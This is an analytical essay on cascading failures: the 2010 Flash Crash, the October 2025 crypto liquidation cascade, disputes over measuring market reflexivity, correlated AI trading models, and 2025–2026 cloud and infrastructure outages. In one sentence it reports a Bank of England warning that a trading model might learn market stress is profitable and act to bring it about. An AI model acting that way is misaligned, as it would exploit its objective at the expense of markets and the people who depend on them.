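Most of the cars stranded in the San Francisco blackout had stopped for the same reason, but a market crash can be much closer to a pure cascade, in which each automatic sale lowers the price and can thereby trigger the next. This happened in American share futures on 6 May 2010 and in cryptocurrencies on 10 October 2025. Both crashes can be explained by fixed rules that people had written in advance, without assuming that a learned model played a part.

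### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

The 2010 crash, known as the Flash Crash, began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000, and investors used it to bet on the whole share market or protect against a fall. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

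Fears about Greek debt had already pushed the market down that day. By 2:30 pm, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shareholdings. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

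The company used a program that targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that way had taken more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes this time.

Tying sales to volume created a feedback loop, because volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. Suppose other traders resell each contract ten times within a minute. Each contract the program sells then adds 11 to the volume, which makes the program sell 9% of 11, or 0.99 more contracts. With this branching number, the average number of further sales each sale triggers, one sale leads to an average total of 100, including the first. With five resales, the branching number is 0.54 and the total is only about 2.

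The resale figures are invented, but contracts did circulate this way. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold what they buy for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then began selling. With few other buyers left, they increasingly sold to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 pm, they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds, and standing offers to buy dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning.

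At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 pm. It sold around 35,000 contracts as the price fell and the other 40,000 during the recovery. The market could evidently absorb the sale once buyers had returned.

Individual shares went through a second crisis while the E-mini was recovering. Traders had spread the fall to the share market by buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a sudden price change, so that staff could check for bad data or a catastrophe not yet in the news. Pausing made sense for each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers for some shares.

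Orders to sell at any price then traded against stub quotes, which are placeholder offers that firms post far from the market price only to satisfy rules requiring them to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. But these prices affected a small part of the market, since over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 pm sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

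### The dispute over the cause

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Together, these traders rarely held more than about 4,000 contracts, long or short, far too few to absorb the selling. Their holdings on 6 May were similar to those of the previous three days, so a change in their behaviour does not explain the timing of the crash.

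Even the ordinary behaviour of fast traders was harmful in a falling market. If offers to buy only 100 contracts remain at an index level of 1,000.00, fast traders can sell to all of those buyers and immediately offer to buy at 999.75. When others keep selling, the fast traders buy 100 contracts at the lower price and make $1,250. On a calm day, this is a small cost to slower traders. During a fall, it uses up the remaining offers to buy sooner and gives slower firms a reason to withdraw.

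The regulators based part of their official report on the first version of the paper, so the two are not independent evidence. Neither identifies the mutual fund as the only seller. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who were building up or reducing a lasting position sold a net 83,599 contracts during the fall. The fund's 35,000 were about 42% of that. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the industry were not convinced by the official findings.

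In April 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a day trader in London, of contributing to the 2010 crash by spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $12.9 million in illegal profits, as Fortune (2016) reported. He was sentenced to a year of home detention, and Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

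Navinder Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how much this contributed to the crash of 6 May 2010. According to FIA (2015), a futures industry body, the authorities alleged that he had been spoofing for five years. If so, spoofing alone was clearly not enough to cause such a crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it, and that a large, badly executed sale in an already nervous market fits the data. This seems the best explanation, though his fake orders may have weakened the market slightly.

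### Forced sales in October 2025

Cryptocurrency traders can bet with borrowed money, and exchanges protect themselves with automatic liquidation. A trader who puts up $1,000 to control $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls by 10%. To avoid covering any further loss, the exchange closes the position just before that point by selling $10,000 of bitcoin, or contracts tied to it, into a falling market.

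On Friday 10 October 2025, Donald Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell about 14.5%, from a high of $122,574 that day to a low of $104,783, according to *Billions in liquidations* by the asset manager CoinShares. Smaller cryptocurrencies fell much further. On the exchange Binance, the Cosmos network's token briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent.

Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions, belonging to over 1.6 million accounts, within 24 hours, according to Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*. That figure includes the borrowed part of the positions, so it overstates what the traders lost. If the average position had been ten times the trader's own stake, the stakes would have totaled about $1.9 billion. A law firm's note, SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, gives almost the same figure as "value destroyed", which is different from the size of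 the liquidated positions.

Falling collateral values also led to forced sales. Traders had pledged other cryptocurrencies as collateral, including USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar. On Binance, its price fell below a dollar during the crash. If a trader has pledged 1,000 such tokens and the exchange values them at 80 cents each, the collateral is worth $200 less, which can trigger a liquidation even if the value of the trader's bet has not changed.

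Some exchanges also closed the positions of traders who had been right. In a futures market, each bet on a rise has a matching bet on a fall. The exchange has no money to pay the winner if the loser's money has run out, nobody will take over the losing position, and the exchange's reserves can't cover the gap. It then closes winning positions by a fixed formula, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. This kept losses from spreading to the exchange, but it could be dangerous for a trader who owned bitcoin and had bet on a fall only as insurance. That trader still owned the bitcoin but no longer had the insurance, so the obvious next step was to sell.

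Buyers disappeared, as they had in 2010. A syndicated article in Mammoth Times (2025) reports that market depth in a group of tokens fell from $1.2 million to $27,000 within 40 minutes. The article does not name the tokens or explain how depth was measured, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The cause of the crash is still in dispute. SKrypto lists a deliberate attack, a systemic failure, too much borrowing and a lack of regulation among the possibilities. The tariff on Chinese goods explains why prices started to fall, but not why the Cosmos token's price dropped 99.97% for a few minutes.

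### When forced sales stop dying out

The loop depends on how much traders have to sell when the price falls by 1% and on the market's depth, which is how much selling it takes to push the price down by 1%.

Suppose a group of traders buys $1 billion of a currency with $200 million of their own money and $800 million of loans. Their lenders limit their holdings to five times their own money. If the price falls by 1%, the holdings are worth $990 million and the traders' own money shrinks to $190 million. Five times $190 million is $950 million, so they have to sell $40 million. In general, traders whose holdings are L times their own money must sell L − 1 dollars for every dollar they lose.

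Suppose a 1% fall in price forces $40 million of sales, and every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. The forced sales then lower the price by a further 0.4%, which forces more sales, and so on. The branching number R, the ratio of each fall to the one before it, is 40/100, or 0.4. An initial fall of 2% therefore grows to 2%/(1 − 0.4), or about 3.3%.

| Sales needed to lower the price by 1% | R | Total fall after an initial 2% |
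|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.20 | 2.5% |
| $100 million | 0.40 | 3.3% |
| $50 million | 0.80 | 10% |
| $45 million | 0.89 | 18% |
| $40 million or less | 1 or more | No limit from the loop itself |

The loop no longer dies out once depth falls to $40 million, the amount that a 1% fall forces traders to sell. Just above that point, small differences in depth have very large effects. The table uses the same amount of forced selling for every 1% fall, which is only roughly right for large falls because traders who have already sold have less left to sell. Real cascades end when the vulnerable positions run out or when low prices attract new buyers.

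Depth also changes during the crash. If it drops from $80 million to $50 million, $30 million and $20 million in successive rounds, an initial fall of 2% causes further falls of 1%, 0.8%, 1.1% and 2.1%. The falls shrink for two rounds before growing again, so a trader watching only the price would have good reason to think after the second round that the worst was over.

The reported drop in depth in October 2025, from $1.2 million to $27,000, multiplies R by about 44. In a market where R is normally 0.03, too low for anyone to notice the loop, R would rise to 1.3.

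### Measuring the branching number of a market

Filimonov and Sornette tried to measure R from market data in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012). They used a Hawkes process, a model that earthquake researchers also use for aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the steady rate of events caused by outside news. Each past event, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by an amount h that fades with time. The total area under h is the branching number R, which also equals the share of events triggered by earlier events. At R = 0.75, each outside event leads to an average of 4 events, including itself, and the other 3 are triggered by earlier events.

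They applied this to 24 million changes in the E-mini's mid-price, the average of the best offers to buy and sell. The branching number was about 0.3 from 1998 to early 2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They attribute much of this rise to automated trading.

During the Flash Crash, the estimate rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95, or from about 4 price changes per outside event to 20. The estimate hardly changed on 27 April 2010, when a downgrade of Greek debt caused a fall of similar size. The method therefore appears able to distinguish a market's reaction to news from its reaction to its own price changes.

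The two researchers also hoped to predict crashes, because the estimate was already above its 95th percentile by 2:30 pm on 6 May. But readings that high occur 5% of the time by definition, so someone who checked every five minutes would see about four a day, nearly always without a crash. Also, the events are price changes of any size in either direction, so a branching number of 0.95 does not mean that each fall causes 0.95 further falls.

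*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) studied the same contract and found a branching number close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. The results differ because the two studies made different assumptions about how long an event's influence, h, lasts. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that h fades exponentially and fitted it to windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Hardiman and colleagues used two months of data at a time and let h fade much more slowly, as a power law, so that a price change this morning can still trigger others tomorrow.

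To explain the apparent rise, they applied the earlier method to simulated markets whose true branching number was always 1 but whose reactions became faster each year. The estimate was well below 1, and it rose steadily, much like the published one, as faster reactions caused more of them to fall inside the 30-minute window.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that the new method was biased upwards. In a market with a quiet morning and a busy afternoon, price changes cluster in the afternoon even if none of them triggers another. Under a model that assumes a constant flow of news, such a cluster can only be a chain reaction. In artificial data of this kind, with a true branching number of 0, the method gave a value close to 1.

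Later work supports the reply. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) let the flow of news vary and firmly rejected a value of 1. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates on high frequency price changes* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that assuming a constant flow raises the estimate by as much as 0.3 in windows of several days, but by little in windows of up to two hours. Sornette co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support. However, the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) cites evidence that influence fades slowly, which counts against the exponential assumption.

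The difference matters because chains of price changes get much longer as the branching number nears 1. Neither side's estimate is a sound basis for judging how close a market is to a crash. But both sides agree that short-term reactions became stronger as trading became more automated, so people have less time to intervene.

### What learned models might change

A learned model can avoid the mistake of the 2010 sell program by taking the price into account and selling more slowly when buyers are scarce. The new danger is that many firms' models may make the same mistake at the same time.

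Suppose that 100 funds each place orders of a typical size σ, sometimes buying and sometimes selling. If their decisions have a correlation of ρ, the typical size of their combined order is

σ × √(100 + 100 × 99 × ρ)

If 100 funds each place an order with standard deviation σ, their combined order has a standard deviation of 10σ when they decide independently, because most of the orders cancel out. At a correlation of 0.1 it is 33σ, and at 0.5 it is 71σ. Once decisions are correlated, adding more funds does little to make orders cancel out, much as comparing several AI weather models helps little when they all miss the same record-breaking events.

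Language models make similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A fund that buys a better model may therefore become more like its competitors.

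Similar answers to test questions don't necessarily lead to similar trades, though. Two funds with the same forecast can act differently if one has to repay loans next week and the other can wait ten years.

Experiments with simulated trading give mixed results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, using language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and copied other traders less than people had. This is the best evidence that AI could calm markets. But when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, the models could be led to follow the herd when herding was profitable.

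*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulated share market in which language models acted as traders. The models kept to their assigned strategies, such as buying undervalued shares or following trends, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. The instructions may therefore matter as much as the model. A thousand funds using one model with different instructions could be safer than ten different models all told to sell when prices fall.

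Regulators mostly worry that AI will make firms behave alike. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that AI could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and react the same way under stress. It adds that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (October 2024) expects AI to make markets more efficient but recommends that authorities review trading halts and the collateral traders must post. *AI financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that crises which used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours.

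These are mainly arguments about what could happen, and no documented crash on the scale of 2010 or 2025 has yet been traced to learned models behaving alike. The disagreement is about whether models would buy or sell in a falling market, and the loop of forced sales shows the effect of each. If a 1% fall forces $40 million of sales and depth is $50 million, then R, the ratio of net sales to depth, is 0.8. If some models treat the fall as a bargain and buy $15 million, net sales drop to $25 million and R drops to 0.5. If the models sell another $15 million instead, R rises to 1.1. Variety helps only if some traders are still willing to buy when others have to sell, and have the money to do it.

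### How trading halts work and what they can make worse

Stop Logic, a function run by the exchange operator CME Group, triggered the five-second pause in 2010. The E-mini had just fallen by 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them (CME Group, 2010). New buy orders could therefore accumulate instead of being filled immediately.

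In the example of forced sales, if depth has fallen to $30 million, R is 1.33 and the cascade grows. If a pause lets depth recover to $80 million, R drops to 0.5, even though the traders still have as much debt. A five-second pause is a very long time for a trading program, though too short for most people to make a decision. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses of this kind, followed by an auction that reopens the market at a single price, so that traders gain no advantage from being a millisecond faster.

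The timing does not prove that the pause ended the crash by itself, since prices might have been low enough to attract buyers anyway. A comparison with the share market, which had no such function, provides better evidence. In other testimony, CME Group said the two markets fell almost in step until the pause, after which the E-mini stopped falling and shares continued to drop. CME Group was defending its own safeguard, but the E-mini also recovers first in the official timeline.

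The same comparison shows a weakness of halts that cover only one market, which is that traders who can't sell there may sell something similar elsewhere. In response to the Flash Crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers that stop trading in individual S&P 500 shares after a large price change.

A halt can also bring on the selling it is meant to prevent. If traders expect the market to close after a fall of 7%, those who need cash have a reason to sell at 5% or 6%, while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen sharply without it, but the two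 limits were so close together that traders had a strong reason to sell quickly after the first halt.

Halts are harder to apply to cryptocurrencies, which trade around the clock on exchanges in many countries. If one exchange stops liquidating positions while prices elsewhere continue to fall, its customers' losses may exceed their collateral, and the exchange has to cover the difference. It can demand more collateral in advance, which makes forced sales rarer but trading more expensive, even on ordinary days.

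## The cloud outages of 2025 and 2026

Feedback loops lengthened several large outages at cloud providers in 2025 and 2026. Programs that receive no answer from an overloaded computer usually resend their requests, which can slow the computer further, much as falling prices in a market crash force more sales. Cloud providers supply computing, storage and network services to other companies. Many businesses depend on the same few providers, so one fault can stop thousands of them at once.

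Only one of these outages, at Cloudflare, started close to a machine-learning model, and an ordinary database query caused the fault.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare relays web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out attacks. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program), and site owners can block requests on the basis of that score. The model's features, the traits it uses to make the prediction, are listed in a file that a database query regenerates every five minutes. The post-mortem by Cloudflare (2025) describes how this file brought down much of the network (times are in UTC):

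1. At 11:05 engineers changed the permissions in a database so that queries could run under the account of whoever had started them. They wanted to stop one user's bad query from affecting others.
2. The change made a second set of tables visible. The query that built the feature file did not specify which database it wanted, so it now returned duplicate rows.
3. The bot filter had memory set aside for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file went over the limit.
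4. Cloudflare's systems automatically sent the file to every machine in the network.
5. The software that relays traffic had no way to handle an oversized file, so it crashed. From 11:28, visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

The company says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled.

At first the network kept recovering and failing again, because engineers were updating the database cluster gradually and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Bad files became more common as the update spread. Once every part had the new permissions, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

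The outage came and went, which is rare for an internal error, and other companies had recently suffered a series of very large attacks, so engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence, and some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's network.

The engineers took just over two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing again with an older version of the file. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

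On machines with the newer relay software, the software crashed before the model could score any requests. The older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so sites with rules against bots turned away real visitors. The model made no wrong prediction in either case, since the zeros came from a failure to generate scores. A plain list of banned addresses could have caused the same crash if it had outgrown a fixed limit.

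The model contributed indirectly. Bots change their tactics quickly, so the model's inputs need frequent updates, and Cloudflare had built a very fast way to send those updates to all its machines. This left no time to notice a bad file on a few machines before it reached the rest, which is a clear example of tight coupling.

### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

A month earlier, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a longer outage in its Northern Virginia region. It disrupted Slack, Snapchat and many other services for over 15 hours, according to *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) puts the duration at about 14 and a half hours and explains the cause.

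Computers find one another through DNS, which turns names into numerical addresses. A program called the Planner regularly drew up a new plan of addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, working independently in separate locations so that updates could continue if one failed.

On the night of 19 October, two of the copies got in each other's way:

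1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor installed the latest.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor then deleted outdated plans, including the one that had just gone into use.

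This left DynamoDB's main address record for the region empty. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Having several Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but it also made this fault possible. Perrow had warned that extra safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to fix it by hand.

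They restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The outage lasted nearly 12 hours more.

Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software holds a temporary lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. Almost two hours after DynamoDB recovered, they limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 am.

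The software that connects new servers to the network then also developed a backlog, so some servers started without a working connection. An automatic health-check system removed these servers when they failed a check and put them back when they passed the next one. The switching overloaded the system, which began taking usable capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic response to failed checks.

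A smaller failure affected customers who wanted to report problems. Systems are often designed to handle a missing response but not an incorrect one. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the account-checking system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

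*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave this kind of failure a name. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and the system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) examined 22 such failures at 11 organisations. It attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failure, and found that retries were the most common reason systems stayed overloaded.

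Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. If a user's program gets no answer within one second, it tries again, up to three attempts in all. The server answers requests in the order they arrive and cannot detect when a program has stopped waiting.

Now the server freezes for five seconds. In the first second, 800 requests arrive. In the next, 1,600 arrive, because programs resend the first 800 alongside 800 new ones, and from then on 2,400 arrive each second. By the time the server resumes, 9,600 requests are waiting. Working at its full capacity of 1,000 requests a second, it needs 9.6 seconds to get through them, so every answer arrives too late to be useful and every program uses all three attempts. Requests therefore keep arriving at 2,400 a second, faster than the server can answer them.

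Without retries, the same freeze would leave 4,000 requests waiting. The queue would shrink by 200 a second, and after 15 seconds new requests would get answers in time again.

| Attempts allowed per request | Load when every answer is late | Demand below which the server recovers by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 per second | 1,000 per second |
| 2 | 1,600 per second | 500 per second |
| 3 | 2,400 per second | 333 per second |
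| 4 | 3,200 per second | 250 per second |

With three attempts per request, the server can comfortably handle a demand of 800 requests a second before the freeze, but afterward demand would have to fall below 333 a second for it to recover without help. A manager who looks only at normal load would see 20% spare capacity and no sign of danger.

In a metastable failure, delays create new requests, unlike in the simple queue model of Waymo's backlog. The EC2 lease failure closely fits this description, although the retries came from AWS's own software rather than from customers. Cloudflare had a milder case after it restored the feature file, when a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed its customer dashboard for another 50 minutes.

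### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to limit retries. If retries may add only 10% to normal traffic, the load in the example never exceeds 880 requests a second, and the server recovers about 28 seconds after the freeze. But the limit also blocks useful retries during minor disturbances. If 30% of requests briefly fail, only about a third of the affected users get a second attempt, and the others see an error that a retry might have fixed.

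Programmers also make programs wait longer before each new attempt, and vary the wait randomly so that the programs don't all retry at once. This helps with short disturbances, but it can't end a lasting overload by itself. If every request still leads to three attempts, 800 new requests a second eventually produce 2,400 attempts a second, however long the programs wait between attempts.

Load shedding means refusing some requests immediately so that the server can answer the rest in time. If a refusal takes a tenth of the work of an answer, the server facing 2,400 requests a second could answer about 844 and refuse the other 1,556. That is slightly more than the 800 new requests arriving each second, so the overload would clear. The operator has to choose which requests to refuse, though. AWS held back background jobs in favour of jobs with a customer waiting, and it was still refusing some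 customers' requests for new servers hours after the database had recovered. If the limit on accepted requests is set too low, the server will also refuse requests on an ordinary busy day.

Staged rollout, in which a company sends a change to a small part of its network and checks for trouble before extending it, would have helped Cloudflare more. If Cloudflare had sent each feature file to 1% of its machines, then to 10%, 50% and all of them at five-minute intervals, the first bad file would probably have crashed only 1%. But half the network would have received every good file 15 minutes late, giving new bots 15 more minutes to get through. Several versions of the file would also have been in use at once, which can make faults harder to trace. Cloudflare's errors came and went because the permission change was itself gradual.

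A simpler protection is to check each new file before using it and keep the old one if anything looks wrong. The bot filter would then have used slightly outdated inputs for a few hours, which seems a minor drawback. Cloudflare has promised to check its own files as strictly as files from customers and to add more switches that turn a feature off everywhere. It had another outage on 5 December (ThousandEyes, 2025).

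### Three outages in five days

On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, became inaccessible to most of its users for almost 24 hours. Microsoft named three causes, which ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports from a post by Charles Lamanna, one of its executives:

- A fix to the company's network gateway servers in July contained a defect. Under certain loads, tasks inside a server blocked one another until it stopped responding.
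- About 15 hours before the outage, the chat service Teams switched over to the gateway that Exchange Online uses, which added traffic.
- Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before.

Microsoft said that the missing capacity would have been harmless by itself. A hypothetical example shows how the causes could combine. Suppose 100 servers normally run at 60% of their limit. If 14 are missing, the rest run at about 70%. If all 100 are working but Teams increases traffic by a quarter, they run at 75%. If both happen, the remaining 86 servers run at about 87%, and if 11 more then freeze, the last 75 reach their limit.

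Microsoft's systems redirected traffic from frozen servers to healthy ones, as designed, but this made the outage worse, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026). Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. Barriers meant to contain such a failure failed to contain it. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that when engineers brought servers back, waiting traffic overloaded them and they froze again. The outage therefore had a metastable phase as well as a cascade.

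The July fix had gone through a staged rollout lasting several weeks, followed by more than three months without trouble. Staged rollout finds only the faults that appear under its own conditions, which is a serious limit. Microsoft's load tests also missed the defect, because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on machines with more cores.

Besides delaying email, the outage led some British hospitals to cancel operations and some staff to go back to paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), which also cites a consultancy's estimate of about $7 billion in losses. Such estimates are rough because much of the postponed work gets done later. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones. Smaller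 zones contain failures better, but each needs its own spare capacity.

The day after the Microsoft outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site in Arkansas. A newly installed router there began flooding the network with connection attempts, as did one installed in Texas about three weeks earlier. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives the rate as 1,000 attempts every four to five seconds, which is low but was enough to destabilise the old equipment. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

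The FAA and its contractor, L3Harris, disagree about the cause. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician had forced the installation through even though a faulty fibre line was preventing the router from being configured properly, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Both accounts could be partly right. To stop the flood, the FAA switched off the broadcasting function on the two routers and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar routers.

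On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble using their accounts. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that the bank blamed a software bug in its own hardware systems, and that its spokesman said other banks were affected only in transactions with Chase. An FBI official traced the trouble to a software release that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, which cites Fox Business. Transactions were posting normally by evening. The cascade was short because the delays reached other banks without making their systems fail.

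### Were AI agents involved?

After three such failures in five days, people suspected a common cause, and some suspected AI agents. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (ABP Live, *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage*, 2026). *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause* (Iseminger, 2026) relays a CBS report that Bedford said investigators had found no evidence of anything related to AI in the air traffic failure. *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026) reports that the FAA had recently begun to introduce an AI tool for managing air traffic, but that the tool's maker denied any connection. Government officials and company leaders described the three disruptions as unrelated, according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*.

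These are mostly statements by organisations about their own failures, and the maker of the AI tool has an obvious interest. But Microsoft and the FAA gave detailed explanations that account for what happened without involving an AI agent. JPMorgan published much less, so its case is harder to judge.

The timing is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. Suppose outages big enough to lead the national news occur independently, 12 times a year on average. The chance that at least two more follow any given outage within five days is about 1.2%. With 12 outages a year, such a cluster should occur by coincidence about once every seven years.

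### Flaws found by AI and hurried fixes

Some people also claim that AI contributed indirectly to some outages. AI models now find security flaws in software very quickly. Attackers can use similar models, so organisations hurry to install fixes, and hurried fixes can cause failures. According to Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched fixes to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress much the same, but that report relies on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, notes that her outlet had not verified the report.

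Microsoft's monthly security release fixed 1,235 flaws in November 2026, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck counts more than 100,000 published flaws so far in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI. In October, organisations around the world rushed to repair flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that the American cybersecurity agency told them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could.

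If each fix had, say, a one in 100,000 chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage would be about 0.06% with 63 fixes and about 1.2% with 1,235. Shorter testing would raise the second figure. The comparison is crude, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into a single update and no organisation uses all of its products. Still, it shows how AI could make outages more common even if every flaw it found were real and every fix worthwhile.

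The claim fits some outages better than others. It fits the NSA's best. In a White House statement quoted by Observer, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed that outage to a software patch. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also suspected that several fixes at once had caused it. JPMorgan's faulty release may have contained security fixes, but the bank has not said so. Microsoft's defect came from a fix, but the fix spread over several weeks and caused no trouble for three months, so it does not seem to have been rushed. The air traffic failure began with the replacement of an old telephone line.

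Delaying fixes is also dangerous, because attackers may exploit some flaws within days of their publication. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He told Forlini that he expects the number of fixes to peak and then decline as companies repair the underlying problems. This expectation is reasonable for old software, but it assumes that companies don't introduce new flaws as fast as AI finds old ones.

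### Could such failures add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that AI could cause a catastrophe without a single decisive event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI interact and gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. The harms include insecure computer systems, manipulation, economic disruption and loss of trust in institutions.

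The outages partly test this, and they appear to count against it. Engineers restored most service within hours at Cloudflare, the FAA and JPMorgan, in less than 15 hours at AWS, and in about a day at Microsoft. Failures that end this quickly seldom overlap. If 12 large outages a year each last a day, the chance that a new one begins while another is in progress is about 3%, compared with 37% if each lasts two weeks. The chance of overlap depends on the number of outages multiplied by their length, so a rise in their number is much less dangerous as long as repairs stay fast.

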